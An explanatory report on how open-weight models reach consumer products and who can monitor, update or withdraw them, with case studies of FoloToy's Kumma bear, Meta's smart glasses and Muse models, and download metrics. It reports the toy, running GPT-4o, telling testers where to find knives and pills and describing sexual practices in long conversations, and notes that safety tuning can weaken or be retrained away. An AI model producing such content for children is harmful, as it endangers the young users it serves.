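# Open-weight models in consumer products and the controls their developers keep

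## What passes to others when model weights are released

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek release such models, and in August 2025 OpenAI did so for the first time since 2019. Other companies build these models into chatbots, smart glasses and other consumer products, often without dealing with the developer that trained them. The developer may still care what its model does in those products, but its ability to control this depends mainly on what the weights are and whose computers they run on.

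### Weights, prompts and tuning

A language model is a very large calculation. It takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Running a model means doing all this on a computer, either owned or rented.

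The weights are the numbers inside the calculation. As NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explains in its account of open weights, training sets their values by means of a great many examples, and the values then determine how the model behaves. If θ stands for all the weights together, what the model does is

p(next token | text so far, θ)

and a company that wants different behaviour has to change either the text or θ.

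Product makers usually change the text with a system prompt, a set of instructions they place before the user's words in every conversation. A toy company might write that the model is a friendly bear talking to a small child. Users usually don't see the system prompt, and it doesn't change the weights θ.

Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on new examples, such as legal drafts or text in a language that the original training neglected. It takes far less skill and computing power than training from scratch. NTIA lists other changes that need no new examples: storing the weights as less precise numbers, deleting some of them, or merging several models into one. A model changed in any of these ways is a derivative.

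Safety tuning is training after the main run that teaches a model to refuse certain requests or handle them with care. This tuning is stored in the model's weights, so anyone who can change the weights can try to change the tuning too. Experiments are needed to show how well the tuning withstands such attempts. A guard model is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks anything that breaks a stated policy. Meta publishes one, Llama Guard, for anyone to use, and product makers can choose whether to install it.

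### Closed, open-weight, open source

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access that companies can give to a model. At the first and most closed level, outsiders cannot use the model at all, as with Google's Flamingo. At the second, they can use it through a single application, as with the image generator Midjourney. At the third, they can use it through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers, as with Anthropic's Claude 4. At the fourth, customers can also fine-tune the model through the API, as with GPT-5.

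All of these count as closed because the developer keeps the weights. This is true even of fine-tuning through an API, where the customer supplies examples and pays for an altered θ, but the developer keeps it and can switch it off.

The fifth level is the first at which anyone can download the weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. The next two levels add the training data and code, one with restrictions on use (BLOOM, from the BigScience research project) and the other without.

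Bengio and colleagues think the term "open source", often used for models of the fifth level, is wrong for most of them. The developers withhold their training code and data, and Meta attaches real conditions to Llama, whereas open-source licences normally place very few on users. The distinction matters much less for control than for reproducing a model or finding out what went into it, since nobody needs the training data to run or alter the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, accordingly treat publication of the weights alone as enough for an open release. Their view is of some interest because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, develops models itself.

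### The parties between training and user

The original developer chooses the training data, trains the model, tunes it for safety and writes the licence. With an open-weight model, it does nearly all of this before release.

A model repository, such as Hugging Face or ModelScope, stores the files and lets people download them. It can refuse a file, delete one or require some formality before the download. It does not run the product and is not involved in what people do with the files afterwards.

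A hosting provider runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it. The provider chooses which version to serve and can add filters, keep logs and cut customers off. A provider that hosts a downloaded model may have no connection with the original developer. A developer can also sell access to its own open-weight model, but this gives it a host's powers only over its own customers, not over people running downloaded copies elsewhere.

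The product maker has the widest choice. It picks the model, hosts it or chooses a host, writes the system prompt, and decides whether to fine-tune the model, whether to add a guard model, and which ages to sell to. Users usually control only what they say to the model, though some products let them change more.

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of an April 2024 workshop with the code-sharing site GitHub, adds the adapter, who fine-tunes a model and passes the result on to others. A consumer product can therefore run on a model that has been adapted more than once, by people the original developer has never heard of. Partnership on AI also points out that one company may fill several roles and that some steps may be repeated or skipped, so the chain is not strictly linear. With closed models, a single company tends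 to fill most of the roles. This may make it easier to say who is accountable, while concentrating control and letting outsiders see less.

### What a host can do, and what a download undoes

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers gains a set of powers just by running it, with little extra effort.

| Power | Model on the developer's servers | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Observe use | Requests and answers pass through its machines, where it can log and scan them | It sees nothing unless somebody reports back |
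| Limit use | It can filter requests, cap their number and refuse some kinds of customer | It can write terms into a licence, but whoever runs the copy decides which filters to apply |
| Suspend a customer | It closes the account, and the product loses the model | There is no account to close |
| Change safeguards for everyone | It alters the model or the filters once, for all customers | It can publish a new version, which others may or may not install |
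| Retire the model | It switches the model off | Old copies go on working |

The row on safeguards is probably both the most important and the one product makers notice least. Every safety-tuned model has faults that appear only in use. Bengio and colleagues point out that a host can roll out a fix to everybody, while an open-weight developer has no guarantee that anyone will install it. As a result, Tse and colleagues note, when many products rely on the same few open models, one uncorrected flaw appears in all of them.

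Releasing weights also lets others decide when to stop using a model. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and other older models from its ChatGPT app, then restored them about three days later after users protested, according to a Gizmodo report reproduced in Language Log's *Large Language Pal restored*. OpenAI made both changes on its own servers and did not need users' consent. Someone running a downloaded model could have kept using it. A product maker can reasonably count this as an advantage of open weights, along with privacy. NTIA observes that people who run a model themselves need not share their data with its developer, which matters in medicine and finance. However, the logs these customers want to avoid are also what a host uses to look for abuse.

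A host, too, has a narrow view of what customers do with a model, according to Tse and colleagues. It sees text arriving from an account, but may have to guess or ask whether a child or an adult spoke the words, and into what sort of device.

A company that only hosts its model can later withdraw access, but a developer that releases the weights gives up that ability permanently. Weights are files, and every copy works as well as the original. Hugging Face can delete its copy, and Bengio and colleagues think such deletions considerably hinder casual misusers, but people who have already downloaded the weights can post them elsewhere. Some releases don't start at a repository. The French company Mistral AI published its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central copy to remove. Tse and colleagues call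 release "one-directional", since a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again.

NTIA notes, however, that very large or heavily used models mostly run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be sent a legal demand to take them down. There is no equivalent recipient for a small model running on a laptop.

### The bear that lost its model

Kumma, a talking teddy bear that the Singapore company FoloToy sells for $99, shows how these powers work in practice. The bear sends what it hears over the internet to a language model and speaks the reply. In the autumn of 2025 the default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a closed model that FoloToy reached through OpenAI's servers, although owners could choose others on a web page.

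Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, tested the bear and two other talking toys for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. Running on GPT-4o, Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. In short exchanges about sex or drugs, it gave a little information and changed the subject, but in conversations of ten minutes to an hour, it explained sexual practices in detail and brought up others the testers had not mentioned, including role play between teachers and students. The testers were adults who persisted with these subjects, and they acknowledge that a child would be unlikely to ask in the same way. OpenAI had said in August 2025 that its safety training can weaken as a conversation grows longer, which is consistent with this pattern.

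The other two toys did better, and at least one of them, Curio's rocket, appears to rely partly on OpenAI too. If so, much of the difference came from what the toy makers added around the model.

OpenAI had most of the powers in the table and had set them up. It told PIRG that its policies require companies using its models to "keep minors safe", that it offers them tools for detecting harmful content, and that it monitors activity for violations. Yet it suspended FoloToy only after PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. Bacon (2025) reported for CNN, in *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?*, that an OpenAI spokesperson cited rules against any use that would "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old". FoloToy's chief executive told CNN on 19 November that the company had withdrawn the bear and its other AI products and was auditing them.

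FoloToy suspended sales of the bear only briefly. On 25 November it announced that it was gradually resuming sales after "a full week of rigorous review", and its website now named a chatbot from Coze, a platform of the Chinese company ByteDance, instead of GPT-4o, according to MustShareNews' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension*. Malay Mail (2025) reported that the news agency AFP had found the bear on sale again by 28 November.

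It is uncertain which model the bear used after that. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the choices on FoloToy's web page and inferred that OpenAI had restored the company's access. Neither company answered his questions. That inference looks weaker now. Landymore reports in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that PIRG's new study, from March 2026, found FoloToy still advertising GPT-5.1 while OpenAI insisted that the company's access remained revoked. PIRG noted that FoloToy's claim might be false. Landymore adds that the company might have opened a new account under another name or might have been running one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

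When PIRG's researchers tried signing up with five AI companies, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI required little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what they planned to build and whether it was for minors. On three of the platforms, the researchers built a working simulated teddy bear in under fifteen minutes each. Suspension closes a company's account, but the company may meet little resistance if it signs up again under another name.

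PIRG retested the bear in December and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or talked about sexual kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. But FoloToy had changed its filters and apparently its model at about the same time, so the retest doesn't show which change caused the improvement.

The original test illustrates the limits of any single developer's power. Kumma explained step by step how to light a match after the testers had switched it to Mistral Large, a model from Mistral AI. Better conduct by OpenAI would not have changed that answer.

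### The same bear on downloaded weights

Suppose that FoloToy, instead of opening an account with OpenAI, had downloaded gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025, and run it on a rented server. A child would notice nothing, since the bear needs the internet either way, but OpenAI's position would be quite different.

A developer cannot see how its model is used when others run it from downloaded weights. The toy's conversations with GPT-4o passed through OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could have looked at them. If the toy had run on downloaded weights, OpenAI would have had no record of the conversations and might not have known that the toy existed. It would have learned of the problem from PIRG's report.

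A developer can forbid a use only if it has a rule that binds the user, so that breaking it has consequences. OpenAI's customers accept its policies when they open an account. Someone who downloads the weights accepts at most a licence, so OpenAI could object only if using the model in the bear breached a term of that licence.

A developer that hosts its model can stop or change how a company uses it without that company's agreement. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to GPT-4o, and could instead have tightened the filters for every toy maker at once. If FoloToy had been running its own copy on a rented server, OpenAI would have had to write letters, go to court if it had grounds, or publish a safer version and hope that FoloToy installed it.

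In discussing open weights, control over a model means the answers to these questions for a given use. The answers can differ. For example, a developer may have the right to forbid a use that it cannot see, and then it depends on journalists, researchers or competitors to report violations. The answers are also not always a clear yes or no, even for a closed model, as the doubt about FoloToy's account shows.

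The controls also differ from one company to another. If FoloToy had bought its access to gpt-oss-120b from a hosting provider, that provider could have kept logs and closed the account, much as OpenAI did. OpenAI could have asked the provider to do so, but the provider could have refused. However it got access to a model, FoloToy could read any conversations it chose to keep, rewrite the system prompt, switch models or stop selling the bear.

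## How open-weight models get into chatbots, glasses and other consumer products

Open-weight models get into consumer products by four main routes. The original developer can build a product on its own model. A product maker can run another developer's published model unchanged, or fine-tune it and sell the result under a new name. The model can also run on a device that the user owns. FoloToy could have used more than one of these routes to put an open-weight model into its bear, and the choice would have determined who could later change or remove the model.

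| Route | Who runs the weights | Who writes the system prompt | Who can update the model | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own product | The original developer | The original developer | The original developer, for everyone at once | Whatever the developer announces |
| Published model, unchanged | The product maker or a hosting provider | The product maker | The product maker, and any host that changes the version it serves | Whatever the product maker discloses |
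| Fine-tuned model, new name | The product maker or a hosting provider | The product maker | The product maker, usually by training again | Often only the new name |
| User's own device | The user's phone, computer or glasses | The app's maker, or the user | Whoever controls the software updates | The model's name if the user downloaded it, otherwise perhaps nothing |

Some products combine routes. For example, a pair of glasses might recognise its wake phrase on the device and send the question that follows to a server.

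### Meta's models in Meta's products

Meta has used both open-weight and closed models in the same glasses, which makes it a good test of what openness changes. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) dates the first release of Meta's open-weight Llama family to February 2023. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, which can work with other media as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable* (2025). Llama powered Meta AI, the assistant in Meta's apps and in the Ray-Ban and Oakley smart glasses it makes with the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica.

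Interconnects' *Let me use my local LMs on Meta Ray-Bans*, from early 2025, explains that the glasses' AI ran mainly on remote servers to save battery. The glasses did not contain Llama but sent the wearer's questions to a copy that Meta was running. Meta wrote that copy's system prompt and could replace the prompt or the model without changing the glasses.

In 2026 Meta replaced Llama 4 on its smart glasses with Muse Spark, the first model from its new Meta Superintelligence Labs. It announced Muse Spark on 8 April and did not release the weights. Fortune (2026) judged the model even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, because at first only selected partners outside Meta could use it, through a private API trial. UploadVR's *Meta's Muse Spark AI Model Replaces LLama 4 On Its Smart Glasses* attributes the change to Llama having fallen well behind other companies' models.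 Meta also claimed that Muse Spark matched Llama 4 Maverick with a tenth of the computing, which is useful in glasses because wearers want immediate answers about what they are looking at.

The new model arrived at different times on different devices.

| Product | Muse Spark arrived | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI app and website | 8 April 2026 | Wherever Meta offered them |
| Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses | Gradually from May 2026 | US and Canada |
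| Meta Glasses, a new and cheaper line | 23 June 2026, at launch | On sale in 17 countries |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display, which has a screen in the lens | Gradually from late July 2026 | US |

The Meta AI app and website had Muse Spark on launch day, according to Engadget's *Meta's Muse Spark model brings reasoning capabilities to the Meta AI app* (2026). A later update to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes it spreading to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Threads.

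UploadVR reported that in May Muse Spark replaced Llama 4 on all Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses except the Display. The report is right about the devices but omits that the change was limited by country. In a 12 May post, quoted in Android Central's *Meta's Muse Spark arrives on AI Glasses Gen 1* (2026), Meta promised the change only in the US and Canada. It still named only those two countries for the older models when it announced its new line of glasses, which *Meta ships first smart glasses powered by its Superintelligence Labs' Muse Spark* (Dotson, 2026) dates to 23 June. The same Ray-Bans bought in France presumably still used Llama, though Meta did not say so.

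The Display kept a custom version of Llama 4 for longer. UploadVR suggests this is probably because its assistant also has to compose something to show on the screen. Meta ended that exception for US owners with a software update, which Android Authority's *Meta Ray-Ban smart glasses are getting smarter* (2026) reported on 29 July. The update may have covered nearly everyone who had a pair, since Meta did not announce sales in five more countries until September.

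Owners did not have to agree to the switch. Meta named the new model in its announcements and gave the assistant a new logo, but kept the name "Meta AI", so someone who never read technology news could easily have missed that the model had changed.

In September Meta launched Muse, an agent (a program that carries out tasks as well as answering questions). Financial Express' *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) reports that Muse can send emails, book travel and buy things, using Muse Spark inside an isolated software environment called Muse Secure VM. Meta also planned to bring Muse to the glasses. Gulf News' *Meta launches new AI glasses in UAE with prices starting at Dh1,160* (2026) listed Muse as available in only the US, Canada and Mexico that month. The UK followed later.

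Meta tells users that Muse cannot see passwords or payment details, that it needs approval before it buys anything or sends an email, and that a separate "security agent" monitors it, according to The News' *Mark Zuckerberg brings AI-powered shopping to UK with Muse* (2026). Reuters had earlier reported employees' complaints that Muse read encrypted Signal messages and displayed random bank balances. Meta says it has fixed these problems. The safeguards and the fix both depend on Meta running the service.

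A host can also choose to limit its own access to users' data. Meta announced a feature called Private Processing that should let its glasses use AI without giving Meta access to the wearer's data. If it works as Meta describes, Meta won't be able to see some requests but will still decide which model answers them.

### Whether Llama in the glasses was open-weight deployment

Anyone could download Llama 4 while it was answering questions from the glasses, so it was partly right to say that the glasses ran on an open model. Researchers could study a copy of Llama without asking Meta, and a competitor could use one in its own glasses.

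But they could do these things only with their own copies. Publishing weights does not take away the developer's copy or give anyone else access to the servers where it runs, so Meta could still log requests, change the prompt, add filters and switch the model off. Interconnects describes an attempt to put Molmo, one of many open models available, on the Ray-Bans. Molmo handles images and text, but the attempt did not get far because Meta kept the glasses closed to outside developers, who had no way to connect a model to the camera and microphone.

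If Meta had never published Llama, the wearer would have had the same glasses, the same assistant and the same lack of choice about the model. The move to Muse Spark comes close to testing this, because Meta replaced a model that anyone could download with one that nobody outside the company could. Both before and after the switch, Meta decided which devices got which model, in which countries and when.

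In discussions of control, it makes sense to reserve the term "open-weight deployment" for products in which someone other than the original developer decides how the weights run. Meta's glasses did not meet that definition because Meta ran its own model in them, even though the model was also public.

People can search the public copy of a model for weaknesses and try them on the developer's own product. But the product may use a different version. The Display's Llama was customized, so someone testing the downloadable Llama 4 was not necessarily testing the model used in those glasses.

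Six months after the glasses went on sale, Meta announced that it was starting to open the Display to outside developers. Being able to put an app on the screen is welcome, but it does not by itself allow a choice of the model that answers when the wearer says "Hey Meta".

### The Muse Spark weights

On 10 August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would soon release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then the latest version. Meta released them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), from the project behind a widely used toolkit for training models, confirms in its title that the release was version 1.2.

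Meta kept its promise by releasing a version of Muse Spark 1.2, but the published model probably differs slightly from the one Meta had been using. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that Muse Spark Open had additional safety training because open weights raise their own considerations.

According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Meta is keeping its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Meta's developer site also lists a newer Muse Spark 1.3, which customers use through Meta's API. A product maker can therefore download Muse Spark Open or send requests to Meta for the newer version. A maker that uses the API depends on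 Meta for access, as FoloToy depended on OpenAI.

The October release of Muse Spark Open did not change who controlled Meta's glasses, but it let other glasses makers build on the model without sending requests to Meta. Those makers would get the weights, including the safety training in them, but not Meta's approval step before purchases, its security agent or its isolated software environment. They would have to build replacements or do without.

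### Other companies running a model unchanged

Meta's announcement lists seven services that sell access to Muse Spark Open, including Together AI, Fireworks AI, Groq and Nebius. It also lists four places to download the weights, including Hugging Face and Google's cloud. A product maker that chooses Together AI, for example, opens an account there and sends it every request without involving Meta.

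This arrangement looks much like the one FoloToy had with OpenAI, except that the product maker can choose among at least seven sellers of the same model. If one seller closes the maker's account, another may open one the same day, and the product can keep working with the same weights and prompt. One host therefore achieves little by ceasing to serve a dangerous toy unless the other hosts do the same. A closed model can also have a second seller, since Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to its Azure cloud customers, as PYMNTS mentions. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's weights, so no company can offer that model without OpenAI's agreement.

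The original developer may still have some influence over the hosts. Meta calls several of them partners, and TechCentral.ie reports that Nebius receives substantial investment from Meta. A host that values the relationship might well listen if Meta complained about a customer, but a host with no business ties to Meta could ignore the complaint.

A product maker can also run the weights itself. Free programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp do the work of loading the model and producing answers. The obstacle is the hardware, and for a large model a rough calculation shows how much of it is necessary. If a model has N weights and the computer stores each in b bits, the weights take up

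N × b / 8 bytes

of memory. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights. At 16 bits each, a common format, they would fill 1,632 gigabytes, and at 8 bits 816 gigabytes, before the computer has set aside any room for users' conversations. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* accordingly warns that open-weight models can need significant computing resources and expertise to run at scale. A small toy company would probably rather pay a host.

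A host that stores a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the model's memory needs, but it also rounds every number, so strictly speaking it is serving a derivative rather than the unchanged model. The effect on the answers may be slight. Still, two products that name the same model can run on different numbers, and a safety test of one does not automatically hold for the other.

Users depend on the product maker to tell them which model a product uses. This was already a problem for Kumma's buyers with a closed model, when FoloToy advertised GPT-5.1 while OpenAI insisted that the company had no access. OpenAI could contradict the claim because it had records of its customers. If a toy company says that its bear runs on Muse Spark Open, Meta has no customer records to check the claim against.

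### Fine-tuned models under a new name

A product maker may fine-tune a model when a system prompt isn't enough. For example, the maker of a companion chatbot, which plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character, wants the character to talk the same way after weeks of conversation. A system prompt can describe the character, but the product has to send the description with every request, and in a long conversation it is a small part of the text the model works from. Fine-tuning instead puts the character's manner into the model's weights.

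Product makers usually customise a model in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect examples of good replies and train the model to make such replies more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Meta invites developers to customise Muse Spark Open, and PyTorch provides software for both methods. According to TechCentral.ie, Wang expects developers in China to use the model and considers that a good thing.

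The product maker can sell the modified model under any name the licence permits. For example, the maker of the code editor Cursor built its own model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The product maker then runs the new weights itself or pays a host to run them, and still writes the system prompt.

A fine-tuned model is harder to update than an unchanged one. Let θ be the original weights and Δ the change that fine-tuning made to them, so that the companion runs on θ + Δ. If the original developer finds a fault and publishes corrected weights, θ₂, the product maker can install those alone, but this removes the companion's character, which was in Δ, along with the fault. It can try θ₂ + Δ, but Δ was trained as a change to θ and may not work properly when added to θ₂. The safer course is to fine-tune again from θ₂ and repeat the tests. Because that costs money and may give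 the companion a slightly different personality, which its users may hate, a product maker with satisfied customers has good reason to keep the old weights.

Users will find it hard to tell which model a companion runs on or how it has been modified. They see the companion's name, and asking it which model it uses doesn't help much, because the answer is also generated text and fine-tuning can change it. The original developer's safety tuning may also have changed along with the personality. The product maker can test for this, but users have no practical way to.

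### Models on the user's own device

A model that runs on the user's device needs no server, and therefore no host. Brilliant Labs plans to run models this way for its Halo smart glasses, which would cost $349 (Tarre, 2026, *Privacy-first AI smart glasses run models on-device*). It announced the plan on 3 March 2026 with two other companies, Neuphonic and TheStage AI. Brilliant Labs would supply the glasses and the software that interprets images from their camera, Neuphonic the models for conversation, and TheStage AI a program that fits the models to phone processors. Much of the computing would happen on the wearer's phone, because glasses have little memory and a small battery.

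The partnership announcement described a product that had not yet shipped, so it cannot show what the finished glasses do. The companies expected to deliver Halo in the first quarter of 2026, which ended that same month. They said that raw video, images and audio would not leave the phone or glasses, because the system would turn them into encrypted embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what was seen or heard. This does not imply that the embeddings would also stay on those devices.

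A local model need not be open. Brilliant Labs' chief executive, Bobak Tavangar, linked the plan for Halo to open-source development, but Tarre does not say which language model the glasses would use or whether the public could download it. A company can also install closed weights on a phone and prevent its owner from accessing them. Whether the weights are open or closed, the company can replace the model through ordinary software updates, as long as the device is online and accepts them. Brilliant Labs would therefore keep some of the control that Meta has over its glasses, even without running the model on a server.

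The user has far more control with Muse Glimmer, which Meta released on 10 August 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. Its 30 billion weights would take up 60 gigabytes at 16 bits each, too much for the graphics processors in ordinary home computers. Campus Technology's *Meta Releases Muse Glimmer, an Open-Weight AI Model* reports that Meta compressed the language model to under 20 gigabytes, or at most a little over 5 bits per weight, so that it can run on a single consumer graphics processor. Most phones still have less memory than that, and glasses have far less.

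Meta distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark, meaning that the smaller model learned from the larger one. So people outside Meta were already running a model with some of Muse Spark's abilities on their own computers two months before Muse Spark's weights came out.

Glimmer is meant for agents. Nvidia, which adapted the model to its own chips, says it can work through local files and operate other applications. A person who downloads Glimmer can write the system prompt, decide which files it may open and choose whether it must ask before deleting one. In a finished app, the app's maker has already made most of these choices, but a determined user can run the same weights in another program.

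Even Muse Spark Open can run at home, but it needs two of Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio computers. Each has up to 512 gigabytes of memory, so the pair can hold all 816 billion weights at about 10 bits or fewer per weight. The model uses only 42 billion of its weights for any one token. At 8 bits per weight and the 1.2 terabytes a second that Meta gives for one chip, reading those takes about 35 milliseconds, which would allow nearly 30 tokens a second if nothing else slowed it down. Reading all the weights for every token would take about two-thirds of a second per token, or a minute or more for a paragraph.

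Meta reports that it used this set-up to fix bugs in a phone app and edit video, with the model running entirely on the two machines. These are Meta's own demonstrations, and few households would buy two such computers. But an owner who got the same results would have a capable agent at home that no hosting provider could switch off.

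## How far open-weight models have spread, and how that is measured

A model's reach is how much it and its derivatives are used, no matter who runs them. Developers have no records of how much downloaded copies are used, so researchers count downloads, published derivatives, and text passing through hosting providers, which should all rise and fall with use. For consumer products, the most useful figure would be the number of people using a product built on the model, but that is also the hardest to get.

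*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open language models and lists the ten most downloaded in each of seven size classes, as of 23 May 2026. The download figures below are the totals of each family's entries on those lists. They are minimums because the lists leave out less popular models. The derivative counts come from Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, except those for DeepSeek and gpt-oss, which come from *The ATOM Report*. It is also the source for the shares of text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts.

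| Family | Downloads, at least | Published derivatives | Share of OpenRouter text, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 1,317 million | 151,448 | 14.4% at most |
| Llama (Meta) | 537 million | About 32,000 | No model in the top ten |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 106 million | Under a tenth of new ones | 27.3% at most, together with Gemma |
| DeepSeek | 101 million | Under a tenth of new ones | 31.1% |
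| Gemma (Google) | 71 million | 82,506 for all Google models | 27.3% at most, together with gpt-oss |

The order depends on the measure. Qwen has more than twice Llama's downloads and nearly five times its derivatives, yet DeepSeek handled at least twice as much OpenRouter text as Qwen. (Qwen's 14.4% is a ceiling. It is what remains of the Chinese models' 72.7% after subtracting DeepSeek and Xiaomi.)

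### Downloads

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a computer requests certain files from its servers. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, explains that the site counts requests for a file such as the model's configuration file, so that a model stored in many pieces is not counted many times. The site also counts HEAD requests, which ask for details of a file without fetching it, so some counted downloads transfer no weights.

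Many other downloads come from automatic tests. Software teams often test every change to their programs, and each test may download a model again. A team whose tests did this 50 times a day would add 18,250 downloads a year without anyone using the model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tests for vLLM, a program for running models, automatically download OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone still uses.

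Several of these researchers work at Hugging Face, and they had records detailed enough to count at most one download per user per day. Under that rule, the team that runs 50 tests a day would add only 365 downloads a year. When they ranked developers, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching them.

Whether Qwen leads DeepSeek in downloads depends on how one counts them. With these corrections, Longpre and colleagues give DeepSeek's account 9.6% of downloads and Qwen's 4.6% among models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Lambert and Brand, who include repeated requests, count 325.4 million downloads for Qwen by September 2025 and only 128.2 million for DeepSeek four months later. Their totals also include older models, so repeated requests may not account for the whole reversal.

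Download totals also depend on who gets credit for a modified model. Three organisations that mainly convert other people's models into more efficient formats had over 22% of the downloads of recent models, according to Longpre and colleagues. A download of a converted Qwen model can reasonably be counted for either Qwen or the converter. DeepSeek's total in the table is ambiguous in the same way, because it includes about 29 million downloads of models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models further.

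Small models collect more downloads than large ones because they are cheaper to run and turn up more often in tests. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. To compare models more fairly, they divide a model's downloads by those of a rival of similar size and the same age:

score = D(t) / C(t)

Here D(t) is the model's downloads t days after release, and C(t) is the tenth-highest download total among models in its size class at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still scored about 20 after 180 days. MiniMax M2.1, from a Chinese company, started at about 4 and had fallen below 1 by day 90. The score corrects for size, but both D(t) and C(t) still include automatic requests.

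Download counts can also understate use. A company may download a model once, keep the files on its own servers and use them to serve millions of people. Cloud companies also keep copies for their customers, and some people get the weights from ModelScope or another site. A model's download count may therefore greatly overstate or understate its use, and it's impossible to tell which from the count alone.

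### Why downloads cannot be turned into consumers

Lambert and Brand put Llama's downloads at 476 million by March 2026. To get from there to a number of consumers, one would have to know the share of downloads that went into consumer products (s), the average number of downloads each product needed (k) and the average number of people using each product (u). Then

consumers = 476 million × s × u / k

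If one download in a thousand was for a consumer product, and each product needed 100 downloads and had 1,000 users, there would be 4,760 products used by about 4.8 million people. If instead one download in a hundred was for a consumer product, and each product needed 10 downloads and had 10,000 users, there would be 476,000 products used by about 4.8 billion people, over half the world's population.

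The second answer is absurd, though none of the individual guesses behind it looks absurd. Changing each guess by a factor of ten changed the result a thousandfold. Hugging Face's download counts give no information about s, k or u, and more exact counts wouldn't either. The formula also double-counts anyone who uses two of the products.

### Published derivatives

A published derivative is better evidence of interest than a download, because someone had to change the model and upload the result. People who upload a derivative to Hugging Face can tag it with the model it came from, and researchers count these tags. Lambert and Brand exclude derivatives with five or fewer downloads and those that only repackage a model for home computers. By their count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Llama's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then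 fell to 11%.

The totals depend on which models are counted as derivatives. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of the Qwen family, or over 200,000 if every model that mentions Qwen in its tags was included. By the summer, the narrower count seems to have grown to the 151,448 in the table, with 180 to 210 new derivatives a day.

These counts miss private derivatives. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own product has little reason to publish the result, because competitors could then use it. The models behind successful consumer products may therefore be the least likely to be counted. The counts also give a student's experiment with six downloads the same weight as a published model that runs in a popular app. They include spam too, and Lambert and Brand attribute most of an odd jump in June 2024 to spam that remained after their filtering.

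### Text passing through hosting providers

Hosting providers measure use in tokens. Token counts reflect actual use more closely than download counts do, because a person or program sent each request and paid for the answer. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand monthly figures for its ten most-used open models. In June 2025, two DeepSeek models accounted for up to 75.6% of the tokens. By January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1%, and Xiaomi, which had released its MiMo-V2-Flash model the month before, had 27.2%.

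The figures cover only the top ten models, so a family whose use is spread over many models can look smaller than it is. Lambert and Brand report that Llama's share fell to zero by August 2025, but this means only that no Llama model was in the top ten. Token counts are also a poor guide to the number of people using a model, since one program that writes software all day can use more tokens than many children talking to toys.

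Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter because they found its choice of models and its customers too limited, and its figures skewed towards models that people cannot easily get elsewhere. The figures would not include a toy company with its own account at Together AI, or a company running weights on rented servers. They also omit use on people's own devices, which may look quite different. In announcing its summer 2026 report, Hugging Face ranked Qwen first and Gemma second among models that people run locally.

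Lambert and Brand argue that all the available measures show the same trend, which holds for their main subject, the rise of Chinese models, but much less well for individual model families. Llama was still second in downloads long after it had left OpenRouter's top ten, and Xiaomi reached more than a quarter of the tokens without a matching number of downloads.

### People using the products

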